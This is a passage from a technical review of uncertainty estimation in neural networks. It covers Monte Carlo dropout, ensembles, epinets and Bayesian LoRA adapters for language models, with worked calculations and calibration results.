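One can also collect samples from the posterior by a random walk through the space of weights, instead of fitting a simple distribution. In the basic version, the program proposes a change to the current weights and compares the posterior probability of the new setting with that of the old one. Both contain the same p(D), so it cancels. The program moves to the new setting if it is more probable, and moves half the time if it is half as probable. Over a long enough run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

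The walk produces a list of weight settings, whose predictions are averaged as in an ensemble. This requires no assumption about the shape of the posterior, but the walk has to be long enough. That is hard to verify, because a walk stuck in one valley can look as if it has converged.

Small random steps explore a space of hundreds of dimensions very slowly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Radford Neal applied to neural networks in 1995, uses the gradient of the loss to make long moves that still have a good chance of acceptance. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which requires less computation, adds carefully scaled noise to ordinary training steps on small batches. Gillis and Trappenberg describe these methods as more faithful to the posterior than variational inference, but computationally demanding and sensitive to their settings.

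### Does dropout's spread shrink with more data?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of a dropout network need not do so, and *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) corrects and expands his argument. Dropout training minimises an average loss over the training examples. Copying every example a thousand times leaves that average unchanged, so the best weights and the spread between runs also stay the same. A Bayesian posterior would narrow sharply, because Bayesian updating counts the copies as new evidence. Osband and colleagues admit that this case is somewhat contrived, but they also work through a more ordinary one.

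Suppose a network has to estimate a single number from noisy measurements. It adds up ten units, each with the same trained weight θ, and each unit stays on with a probability of one half. Leaving out weight decay, the value of θ that minimises the average squared error is the mean of the measurements divided by 5.5. If the mean is 11, then θ = 2. On average five units are on, so the average prediction is 10, and the standard deviation over runs is

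2 × √(10 × ½ × ½) ≈ 3.2

The number of measurements appears nowhere in this calculation. Dropout gives a spread of 3.2 after 100 measurements and still 3.2 after 10,000, where the exact posterior in the earlier example narrowed from 0.5 to 0.05. More generally, with d units that each stay on with probability p,

spread / average prediction = √((1 − p) / (p × d))

which is 32% here. The spread is thus a fixed share of the answer. Adding 100 to every measurement would raise it from about 3 to about 32, though nobody would have become any less certain.

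Osband and colleagues also trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on a simple regression task, because a sum of ten units is much simpler than a typical neural network and a deeper network has more ways to adapt. The spread of its dropout predictions did not converge as they added data, while the spread of an ensemble trained on resampled data behaved much more sensibly.

This matters when a program acts on its uncertainty. For example, suppose a player has two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. Each round, the player draws a sample from the posterior and chooses the machine that looks better in that sample. As the posterior narrows, the player makes fewer mistakes, and the total loss from them grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. If the samples come from a fixed dropout distribution instead, the rate of mistakes never falls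 to zero, so the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Gal and Ghahramani had already found something similar when they trained a simulated agent to collect rewards in a small two-dimensional world. The agent used dropout to decide when to explore. It passed a reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while the standard method took 175, but it stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. They attributed this to the agent still sampling random moves.

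Osband and his co-workers had also reported the opposite fault in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016). In a small regression task, the dropout samples stayed so close to their mean that they greatly understated the uncertainty. The two findings are compatible. If the dropout rate and the size of the weights set the spread, it can be too wide where data are plentiful and too narrow where they are missing.

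Dropout's defenders accept part of this criticism. In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), Gal, Hron and Kendall agree that the dropout rate has to fall towards zero as the data grow. They explain that with a fixed rate, a network can reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, which it needs to fit the data. The simple remedy is to train with several rates and keep the one that gives the best likelihood on held-out examples, but trying many combinations takes a lot of computation for large networks. Gal's 2016 thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, already contained a procedure for optimising the rates.

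Concrete dropout learns the dropout rate during training. An on/off switch has no gradient, so Gal and colleagues replace it with a continuous value that is nearly always close to 0 or 1. The loss includes a term that pushes the rate towards 50%, but they divide this term by the number of training examples so that it matters less as the dataset grows.

They tested this on points from the line y = 2x + 8 with noise of standard deviation 1, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. With 10 points, the learned dropout rates were near 50% in every layer, and with 10,000 points they fell to between 20% and 40%. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty also fell, and the estimate of the noise approached its true value.

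This answers the part of the objection about a fixed rate, but it doesn't show that the spread shrinks at the right speed. In the ten-unit example, lowering the dropout rate from 50% to 20% only halves the relative spread, while an exact posterior would typically narrow about 32-fold as the data grow from 10 to 10,000 points. The comparison is rough because the larger network could also adjust its weights. Osband and colleagues grant that learned rates improve the approximation in the long run, but point out that the method gives no guarantee of how fast this happens or how large the remaining error is.

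Their alternative is an ensemble in which each member is the sum of a trained network and a second network with fixed random weights. Training makes the sums agree on the data, while the random networks keep them different elsewhere. If each member also trains on freshly perturbed data, the procedure gives exact posterior samples for a linear model with Gaussian noise. They had found that plain ensembles can fail too. In one trained on eleven points, ten with the value zero and one with a positive value, the members fitted the points exactly and showed almost no uncertainty anywhere.

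### Overconfidence between clusters of data

Some faults remain even with more data and a better dropout rate. If the training data form two clusters with nothing in between, a model should ideally be less certain in the gap. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that some approximations cannot express this extra uncertainty in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

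The proof for dropout starts from the fact that the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. Dropout switches the units on and off independently, so the variance of the output is the sum of the units' separate variances, each proportional to the square of the unit's activation. Along a straight line through the input space, the square of a ReLU activation is zero up to some point and then curves upwards. A sum of such curves never curves downwards, so the variance can't peak between two clusters. If it is 0.01 at one cluster and 0.02 at the other, it is at most 0.02 everywhere on the line between them.

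For mean-field Gaussians the limit is slightly looser and holds only on certain lines. For example, if a line between the two clusters passes through the origin, the variance at points closer to the origin than either cluster can't exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends, which is 0.03 here. A better prior or training procedure can't remove either limit, because both come from treating the weights as independent. Correlations between weights could produce the missing rise in variance between the clusters.

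To find out whether the true posterior has one, Foong and colleagues trained networks of 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in a plane. As references they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process that the network becomes when its hidden layer is infinitely wide, which can be solved exactly. The two references gave almost indistinguishable results, with much higher uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than near the data. Dropout and variational inference gave no higher uncertainty in the gap than at the clusters. In the plots, the scale of standard deviations goes up to about 8.6 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 1.2 for dropout and 0.4 for variational inference.

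A standard benchmark for Bayesian methods, also used in Gal and Ghahramani's paper, tested networks with one hidden layer. It splits the data at random, so most test points lie in the same regions as the training points, and this fault could easily go unnoticed.

Deeper networks can avoid this limit in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that with two or more hidden layers, both approximations can match any continuous mean and variance as closely as one likes, provided that dropout does not apply to the inputs. But training may not find such a good approximation. When they compared networks of one to ten hidden layers with the corresponding Gaussian processes, the deeper networks could still be similarly overconfident. They also tested active learning on a real dataset, where knowing about the gaps helps to choose the next example. Exact inference improved the results considerably, but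 both approximations lost that benefit.

These results concern regression with few input variables and little data, where it is clear what lies between clusters and an exact reference is available. A gap between clusters is harder to define for photographs or text, so there the theorem serves only as a warning that independent weights restrict what an approximation can express.

### Dropout against ensembles

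*Trustworthy Machine Learning* compares dropout and ensembles on MNIST. Adding ensemble members improves the classification error, the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score. Adding dropout runs also helps at first, but the scores soon level off at notably worse values than the ensembles'. A second comparison, on photographs of house numbers, gives the same result. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that people now treat Monte Carlo dropout as "a method that does not really work".

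That verdict is stronger than the textbook's evidence for it. Both comparisons come from the deep ensembles paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, so the textbook adds no independent test. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also caution that the better likelihoods and Brier scores in their ImageNet results may simply reflect higher accuracy. The same caution applies to MNIST, where the ensemble was also more accurate. The ranking also varies between tests, as the calibration results of Ovadia and colleagues on CIFAR-10 showed.

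The 2026 survey by Gillis and Trappenberg nevertheless supports the general ranking. In their classification, the strongest uncertainty estimates consistently come from methods that train explicit members over the whole network and reach several valleys of the loss, a group that does not include dropout. This is a judgement based on published literature rather than a new experiment, but it draws on a much wider range of work than the MNIST comparison.

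### How good is the reference?

Comparing dropout with ensembles shows which one scores better on a task, but not whether either is close to the posterior. Checking that requires a comparison with long Markov chain runs. Izmailov and colleagues published the best-known such reference in 2021 with full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the entire training set for every step. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a gold standard. According to them, it confirmed that approximations needing less computation often differ substantially from the posterior.

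Such a reference requires so much computation that it is limited to small networks. If each sample takes 100 steps and one wants 100 samples, the program has to go through the training data 10,000 times. That is feasible for a small network and a modest dataset. Large language models typically go through most of their training text only about once, so the same procedure would take thousands of times as much computation as training the model. Even in their low-dimensional experiments, Foong and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only on networks with one or two hidden layers and relied on the Gaussian process for deeper ones.

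An exact posterior would also be only as good as its prior. A common choice is a standard Gaussian for every weight, whatever the size of the network. Foong and colleagues calculated that in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, this prior implies outputs with a standard deviation of about 1,000 before any data are used, although researchers usually rescale their data to a standard deviation of about 1. They avoided this by using smaller prior variances for wider layers. A method could therefore estimate epistemic uncertainty poorly even if it matched the posterior perfectly, while a very inaccurate approximation could, by luck, give useful estimates.

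## Why were the first tests on language models small?

Researchers first tried dropout and ensembles on transformers, the type of network used in modern language models, between about 2020 and 2022. Most used classifiers of around 100 million parameters, although the largest language models already had hundreds of billions. Training several copies of a large model cost too much, many large models had been trained without dropout, and outsiders could not access the weights of some other large models.

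### The cost of several members

A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how the weights should change. With 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, that comes to

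6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations

An ensemble of five such models needs 4.2 × 10²³.

Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A company with 1,000 of these chips could train one member of the ensemble in about ten days and all five in seven weeks. A university group with eight chips would need more than three years for the first member and about 17 years for all five. The company could also use the same computation to train a single, more capable model instead of the ensemble.

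Fine-tuning, or training a pretrained model further on a particular task, takes far less computation. Fine-tuning a model of 110 million parameters on a million tokens takes about 6.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, or seven seconds on one of these chips. Almost anyone can fine-tune an ensemble of small classifiers, as long as all the members start from the same pretrained network.

An ensemble also needs more memory and computation after training. At two bytes per weight, one model of 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes of memory, and five take up 70. Processing a 500-token answer requires about 7 × 10¹² operations with one model and five times as many with all five. Monte Carlo dropout stores only one model, but running it 100 times takes 100 times the computation.

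Researchers still choose which methods to try based on how much computation they require. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues, 2024) ruled out ensembles because they require several training runs, and used dropout, the Laplace approximation and a small added network instead. Other researchers save computation by training small adapters on one frozen model.

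In February 2026, Park, Yeom and colleagues still described deep ensembles as prohibitively computationally demanding for models with billions of parameters, in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*. To create a reference ensemble for testing their own method, which needs less computation, they added random low-rank noise to the weights of a single 8-billion-parameter model, producing ensembles of as few as three members. Fort and colleagues had found, in image classifiers, that such variations around one trained solution were much less diverse than separately trained models. Agreement with this reference therefore shows that the method can imitate the noisy copies, but not that it would match a full ensemble of separately trained models.

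### Models trained without dropout

Monte Carlo dropout avoids repeated training, but it assumes the network was trained with dropout, and some large models were pretrained without it. According to the 2022 paper on PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, pretraining used no dropout, although most of the later fine-tuning used a rate of 10%. Google also reports in its notes on version 1.1 of its T5 model that turning dropout off during pretraining improved quality, and it advises users to turn it back on for fine-tuning. Dropout is mainly used to reduce overfitting, which is less of a problem for a model trained on most of its text only once.

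One can still switch off random units in a model trained without dropout, but Gal and Ghahramani's argument no longer applies, because it relies on training with dropout to fit the approximate posterior. Runs with different units switched off may then disagree because the network never adapted to missing units, rather than because it lacks knowledge. Fine-tuning with dropout only partly solves this, because it gives the network little time to adapt.

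Dropout at prediction time can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) covers 19 transformer models, with 100 dropout runs for each test example. At the baseline setting, accuracy fell sharply in 53% of the models, and some models specialised for one task lost up to 24 percentage points. High dropout rates reduced accuracy by 27 points on memory tasks but by only one point on reasoning tasks. Larger models were not consistently more robust. If a model gets facts wrong because dropout has removed the units that store them, the disagreement between runs will overstate the model's epistemic uncertainty.

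Dropout did better in *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026), where it was competitive with other methods on two sets of multiple-choice questions, both for estimating confidence and for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Its main drawback was that it took much longer to run. So dropout can work on language models, but one has to check first that the model stays accurate with dropout on.

### Models without public weights

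The methods described so far also need more than a model's output. Dropout requires switching off units in the network, the Laplace approximation requires the curvature of the loss, and a full ensemble requires the training data and code. Developers of closed models typically give outsiders only the generated text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Some offer fine-tuning as a service, which could produce several ensemble members, but they would all start from the same pretrained weights.

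Outsiders can still ask a closed model the same question several times or reword it, but its answers vary both when it lacks knowledge and when many answers are acceptable. Park and colleagues say that resampling and paraphrasing methods often mix these two kinds of uncertainty.

Access became easier when developers released the weights of larger models. In their 2024 study, Ahdritz and colleagues used open LLaMA and Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. But researchers at DeepMind also ran their experiments on small models, even though DeepMind had very large ones, so lack of access doesn't fully explain why the early tests were small.

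### Dropout and ensembles on small text classifiers

Many early tests used BERT, a Google model from 2018, or one of its successors. BERT turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, and a small final layer uses those numbers to choose a class. It was not designed to write text. In *To BAN or not to BAN*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2020) applied Monte Carlo dropout to a BERT classifier of hate speech and found that the method could identify less reliable predictions.

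*How Certain is Your Transformer?* (Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues, 2021) found that dropout also helped to detect likely errors on three classification tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). Ordinary dropout beat the network's own confidence only when every dropout layer was active, which requires running the whole network each time. The paper also introduced a version that needs less computation because it varies only the last layer, and that chooses which units to keep so that the runs differ more.

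In *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) extended these tests to finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text, using the CoNLL-2003 dataset. They used two models, ELECTRA with 110 million parameters and DeBERTa with 138 million. For SST-2 and CoNLL-2003 they kept only 10% of the training data, to imitate a shortage of labels.

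To score a method, they ranked the predictions by uncertainty and measured how errors accumulate as one accepts less and less certain predictions. A good method puts the errors last, so a lower score is better. These are the average scores for ELECTRA over six runs:

| Task | Ordinary network | Dropout, total uncertainty | Ensemble, total uncertainty | Ensemble, disagreement only | Distance from training data |
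|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning (MRPC) | 22.3 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 20.7 | 13.4 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 17.9 | 14.0 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 49.5 | 43.0 | 43.7 | 50.2 | 40.1 |
| Names, whole sentence (CoNLL-2003) | 18.8 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 13.2 | 17.3 |

Dropout and ensembles both improved on the ordinary network when the score was total uncertainty. Disagreement alone, measured as the variance of the members' probabilities, was much less consistent and gave no improvement on CoLA. A method can do well at error detection by estimating total uncertainty well, so these results provide little evidence that the members' disagreement measures missing knowledge.

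The method in the last column compares the network's internal representation of an input with those of the training examples in each class. It needs only one run of one network, yet on the three classification tasks it did as well as the two methods that need more computation. It did worse than both on names.

The gains over using an ordinary network's own confidence were modest. If people label the 20% of MRPC examples about which a model is least certain, overall accuracy rises from 88.4% to 96.0% when uncertainty is estimated using a version of dropout that adds a penalty during training. That is 1.3 percentage points more than with the ordinary network's confidence.

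Pei, Wang and Szarvas (2021) changed the transformer itself in *Transformer Uncertainty Estimation with Hierarchical Stochastic Attention*. They added randomness to attention, the part that determines which words to combine. Their method matched dropout and ensembles on unfamiliar inputs.

### Epinets

An epinet is a small network added to a large one so that a single model can give many different predictions, as an ensemble does. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, noting that computing costs often limit ensembles to ten members or fewer. The combined prediction is

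prediction(x, z) = base network(x) + epinet(features of x, z)

where x is the input and z is a list of random numbers called the epistemic index. The features are usually the base network's last hidden layer. Each value of z works like a different ensemble member:

1. Run the base network once on the input and keep its output and features.
2. Draw a random z and run the epinet on the features and z.
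3. Add the epinet's output to the base network's output, and convert the sum into probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new values of z, and measure how much the probabilities vary.

Suppose the base network gives "yes" a probability of 50% on a yes/no question. If the epinet adds 2 to the score for one z and subtracts 2 for another, the probability becomes 88% for the first and 12% for the second. If it adds almost nothing for any z, the probability stays near 50%, and the model treats the question as a toss-up.

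The epinet has a part that learns and a part with fixed random weights, as in the ensembles with random prior networks that Osband had helped develop. Training reduces how much the output varies with z on familiar inputs, but some of that variation should remain on unfamiliar ones. The epinet's errors do not change the base network's features during training, and Osband and colleagues found that this made training more reliable.

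They also proposed a different test of epistemic uncertainty, in which the model predicts several labels at once. For example, a model might give a drawing a 50% chance of being labelled a rabbit and a 50% chance of being labelled a duck. If people are evenly split, the labels from two people are independent, and each of the four possible pairs has a probability of 25%. But if everyone would give the same label and the model can't predict which, it should give 50% to "rabbit, rabbit" and 50% to "duck, duck".

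When both people answer "duck", the first joint prediction has a loss of 2 bits and the second a loss of 1 bit. When they disagree, the second has an infinite loss because it gave that pair a probability of zero. The loss on a single label would be 1 bit in every case. Joint predictions can therefore test whether a model has the right kind of uncertainty, but this requires several related questions whose answers can be marked.

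On ImageNet, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, while using fewer parameters than two of those networks. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that the epinet also kept a large advantage in joint predictions on shifted ImageNet data.

The first test on a language model used classification tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022), Osband, Asghari and colleagues added an epinet with two hidden layers of 50 units to BERT, which has just over 100 million parameters. They tested it on the eight classification tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. At each training step, the program took 40 examples without their labels, selected the four whose predictions varied most over ten values of z, and trained on those.

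For comparison, they trained ordinary BERT on random subsets of the data, with settings tuned separately for each subset. On average, the epinet matched BERT trained on the full dataset with half as many labels. Selecting examples by total entropy did not match full-dataset BERT on MNLI, the largest task, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Dropout and ensembles also reduced the labels needed, but they used more computation than the epinet.

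Some of the benefit may come from the epinet itself rather than from the disagreement score. On MNLI, an epinet that selected examples by total entropy also beat the baseline, though by a smaller margin. Osband and colleagues explain that MNLI has few noisy labels, so total and epistemic uncertainty are highly correlated there. MNLI is therefore a favourable test, since a method can do well on it without separating the two.

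The researchers chose BERT for the first tests because it was a clear benchmark with open code that didn't require a massive computing budget. They acknowledged that it was "quite small" compared with later models, but expected the results to carry over to related tasks. Two years later, Ahdritz and colleagues observed that epinets had generally been evaluated on familiar data and simple classification tasks, with models "at and below 100M parameters", and had had limited success elsewhere. The ImageNet test on shifted data is a partial exception.

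The range of tests has since grown a little. Felicioni and colleagues tested epinets, dropout and the Laplace approximation with a pretrained language model that decided whether to publish user comments. The model learned a comment's reward only if it published the comment, so it sometimes had to try an uncertain option to learn. All three methods led to better decisions than always choosing the option with the highest predicted reward. But the model still output a predicted reward for each action rather than text. In late 2025, researchers were still adding epinets to BERT, as in *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages*.

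### Ensembles of reward models

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) also tested ensembles, on larger models that judge free text. These reward models score a text by how much people would like it, and developers use the scores to train language models. The texts in the study were machine-written summaries of Reddit posts, and the training data contained about 93,000 comparisons in which a person had chosen the better of two summaries.

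Their main reward model had 417 million parameters, and they also tested versions with 117 million and 1.3 billion. All three belonged to DeepMind's Gopher family, whose largest model has 280 billion. To make an ensemble, they copied one pretrained model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned each entire network on a different random half of the comparisons.

The first experiment tested active learning by letting the program choose the 4,096 comparisons for which it would receive human labels. It picked each one from 16 randomly drawn candidates. Picking the candidate on which the members disagreed most was no better than choosing at random. Neither was choosing by total uncertainty or by the preferences of a randomly chosen member.

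This could have happened even with good uncertainty estimates, for example if all the comparisons were about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore tested the estimates directly:

1. They trained one model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth.
2. They drew artificial labels from these probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the data.
3. For each test comparison, they measured how far the ensemble's prediction was from the true probability, and how much its members disagreed.
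4. They calculated the rank correlation between error and disagreement.

The true probabilities are known in this test, so errors caused by missing knowledge can be separated from noise in the labels. This is rarely possible with human data. The rank correlation between the ensemble members' disagreement and the error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error ranks (0.36 squared). The ensemble's overall probabilities were still well calibrated.

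Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few examples because the weights can stay close to their pretrained values, but this also limits how much the members can differ. They suggested pretraining several smaller models separately, or building uncertainty into pretraining itself. They did not test their explanation, although later studies measured how much diversity shared training removes. They cautioned that they had studied only one task.

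A few months later, Osband and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about ensembles in the BERT paper that Irving co-wrote. Their ensemble members also shared one pretrained model but still helped to select useful examples, so sharing a pretrained model can't fully explain the earlier failure. Noisy labels may be part of the explanation. Most GLUE questions have a fairly clear answer, while people often disagree about which summary is better. Even when trained on all the comparisons, the 417-million-parameter reward model matched human choices only about 62% of the time. With labels this noisy, 4,096 comparisons may be too few for any selection method to show a clear advantage. But label noise can't fully explain the weak correlation in the second test, where the true probabilities were known.

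## What do adapters make possible on larger language models, and how were they tested?

An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen pretrained model. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), dates from 2021. Several adapters can share one copy of the pretrained model, so from 2023 researchers could apply ensembles and Bayesian approximations to models with 7 billion parameters or more.

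### How much an adapter saves

LoRA leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

output = W₀x + (α/r) BAx

where r is the rank and α is a fixed scaling factor. If the rank is 8 and the layer is 4,096 numbers wide, A compresses the input to 8 numbers and B expands them to 4,096 again. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so at first the adapter has no effect. After training, developers can add the product to W₀, and the model then runs as fast as before.

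Suppose a model has 32 layers of width 4,096, with adapters of rank 8 on the query and value matrices, which are two of the matrices in each layer's attention mechanism. The numbers of weights are:

- one full matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million;
- one adapter matrix pair: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536;
- all 64 pairs: 64 × 65,536 ≈ 4.2 million.

A model of this shape has about 7 billion weights, so the adapter increases the number of weights by 0.06%. Five adapters and one shared model take up little more than 14 gigabytes of memory, compared with 70 gigabytes for five full models.

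The saving in computation is much smaller, because every ensemble member still needs its own run through the full model. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* that one method that averages ten sampled adapters took about ten times as long to answer questions as an ordinary adapter.

### Turning a language model into a classifier

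Most tests of these methods use multiple-choice questions and never ask the model to write a sentence. The procedure is:

1. Put the question in the prompt and list the options, each with a letter.
2. Run the model once and read its probabilities for the next token.
3. Keep the probabilities of the answer letters.
4. Treat them as the output of a classifier, and compute its accuracy, entropy or calibration.

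In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) reduced Mistral-7b's output from probabilities for 32,000 tokens to six probabilities, one for each letter from a to e and one for all other tokens combined. This lowers the maximum entropy from about 15 bits to 2.6. The sixth probability was almost always near zero even before fine-tuning, so the model already followed the answer format.

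They also fine-tuned the model only on the answer token, so the adapters learned to choose a letter and can disagree only about which one. This avoids the problem of different wordings, because each answer is a single letter. But the probability of "b" doesn't show what the model would have written without seeing the options.

The usual measure of calibration in these studies is the expected calibration error. The experimenter sorts the predictions into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 60 answers have 95% confidence but 80% are right, and 40 have 70% confidence but 65% are right, the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

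### Ensembles of adapters

The most direct method trains several adapters separately, each with different random values in A, and averages their predictions. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) reports tests of this method on LLaMA-13b, a model with 13 billion parameters, using commonsense multiple-choice questions. With strong weight decay, the ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter. Adapter ensembles also did better than Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles made by fine-tuning only the last layer.

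Balabanov and Linander gave the method a Bayesian interpretation. Their prior is a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights, which adds a penalty to the loss for moving away from them:

penalty = (λ/2) × sum of the squared entries of BA

They trained five adapters of rank 8 on each of three datasets: CommonsenseQA and the science and social science parts of MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. Each adapter had 3.4 million weights, fewer than in the example above because Mistral's value matrices are narrower.

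The members began to overfit after a couple of passes through the data. Their accuracy hardly fell, but they became more confident in their wrong answers. On CommonsenseQA, averaging five members reduced this overconfidence considerably, because the members were confident in different answers. On the two MMLU datasets, five members did not differ significantly from one. Balabanov and Linander attribute this to the small training sets, which the adapters overfitted before learning anything general.

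Most adapter studies measure only the calibration or likelihood of the averaged prediction, but Balabanov and Linander also calculated mutual information. After training on CommonsenseQA, the ensemble members disagreed more on MMLU questions than on new CommonsenseQA questions, as one would hope, although the scores for the two sets overlapped a good deal. But after training on the science questions, the members disagreed more on new science questions than on the other two datasets, on which they had not been fine-tuned. Balabanov and Linander suggest that science is harder for this model, and that it had already learned much of what it needed for the other two datasets during pretraining.

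Another of their results shows a weakness of mutual information. When the ensemble trained on CommonsenseQA got science questions wrong, it often had high entropy but low mutual information, because its members all gave substantial probability to the same several answers. Balabanov and Linander take this as a sign that the model lacked the knowledge, or perhaps the capacity, to answer. They classify uncertainty caused by the limits of an architecture as aleatoric. But a better model could answer these questions, so the uncertainty is epistemic by the usual definition, and mutual information did not capture it.

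### A Laplace approximation over the adapter

In 2024, Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to adapters. Their method needs only one ordinary fine-tuning run, then a second pass through the data to estimate the curvature of the loss with respect to the adapter's weights. It averages predictions over the resulting Gaussian over the weights. The full curvature matrix would be too large even for an adapter with 4.48 million weights, so the method approximates each layer's part of it by combining two much smaller matrices. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this uses about 5 million numbers and lengthens training by 12%, but makes predictions take more than four times as long.

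Lin and colleagues compared the Laplace method with an ordinary adapter on Llama-2-7B, using six multiple-choice datasets. Calibration error fell most, from 30.8 to 7.8 percentage points, on the small version of WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two words fits a sentence. Across all six datasets, it ranged from 7.4 to 30.8 points with the ordinary adapter and from 1.9 to 7.8 with the Laplace method. Accuracy changed by at most two points, as expected, since the Gaussian is centred on the adapter that ordinary training had already found.

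### Variational adapters

BLoB, published by Wang, Shi and colleagues in 2024, learns uncertainty during training, whereas the Laplace method adds it afterwards. BLoB applies variational inference to A, learning a mean and a spread for each entry, but learns only a single value for each entry of B. To make a prediction, it usually samples A ten times and averages the model's outputs.

In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, BLoB reduced the calibration error on the small WinoGrande dataset from 30.8 to 9.4 points. It also improved accuracy on five of the six datasets, by up to four points. Two later methods set the spread differently. TFB starts from a trained adapter and searches for a suitable Gaussian around it, so it needs no further training. C-LoRA adds a small module that lets the uncertainty depend on the input.

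Lin and colleagues' own method, Bayesian-LoRA, puts the uncertainty in much smaller matrices. It draws a random 9 × 9 matrix for each of A and B, and learned projections expand these into the full adapter, with some added noise. The small matrices start with a Gaussian distribution, which an invertible network called a normalizing flow can make more complicated. The method adds only 0.42 million weights and makes training 23% longer. If the randomness shrinks to zero, it becomes ordinary LoRA.

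Bayesian-LoRA had the highest accuracy on five of the six datasets. Lin and colleagues highlight its 84% reduction in calibration error, to 4.9 points, on the small WinoGrande dataset. But the Laplace method was better calibrated on four of the six datasets.

Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, add noise to A in proportion to the size of each weight, and a small network adjusts the overall amount for each input. On Llama-3-8B, their method was more accurate than ordinary LoRA on all eight commonsense datasets, but their main language results cover only accuracy. They measured calibration on photographs, where the improvements over LoRA were small. On a materials science task, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.35, against 0.31 for an ensemble of LoRA adapters. These results are some evidence for the method, but not for its uncertainty estimates on text.

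Zhang and colleagues simplified the idea further in July 2026. The product BA is a sum of r components, one for each column of B and the matching row of A. Their method, DALorRA, puts a random on/off switch on each component and learns the probability that the switch is on. This closely resembles concrete dropout, applied to the adapter's components instead of the network's units. With rank 8 and 65 adapted matrices, DALorRA adds only 520 parameters. Learning the probabilities worked better than switching off a fixed number of components at random.

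### How much the calibration results show

Zhang and colleagues compared the three families on Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns below show averages over six multiple-choice datasets. The last column shows results on college chemistry and physics questions after fine-tuning on elementary science questions. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on college questions |
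|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 85.1% | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 85.2% | 11.2 | 32.0 |
| Ensemble of adapters | 85.8% | 10.2 | 22.9 |
| Laplace approximation | 84.5% | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| BLoB | 84.5% | 4.7 | 13.6 |
| TFB | 84.3% | 4.9 | 15.8 |
| C-LoRA | 84.3% | 8.9 | 28.4 |
| DALorRA | 85.1% | 4.1 | 15.0 |

The ensemble was the most accurate, but it was much worse calibrated than the Laplace method and BLoB. In the image tests by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles had usually done better than the Bayesian approximations. One possible reason for the difference is that adapters on a shared model are too similar to each other.

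Researchers who propose a new method usually run the competing methods themselves, and the results don't always agree. On the easier of two sets of school science questions, Lin and colleagues found that the Laplace method improved the negative log-likelihood from 0.54 to 0.41 on Llama-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues found that the method worsened it from 0.46 to 1.04 on Llama-3.1-8B. The different models may explain part of this, but such a large reversal suggests the implementation matters too.

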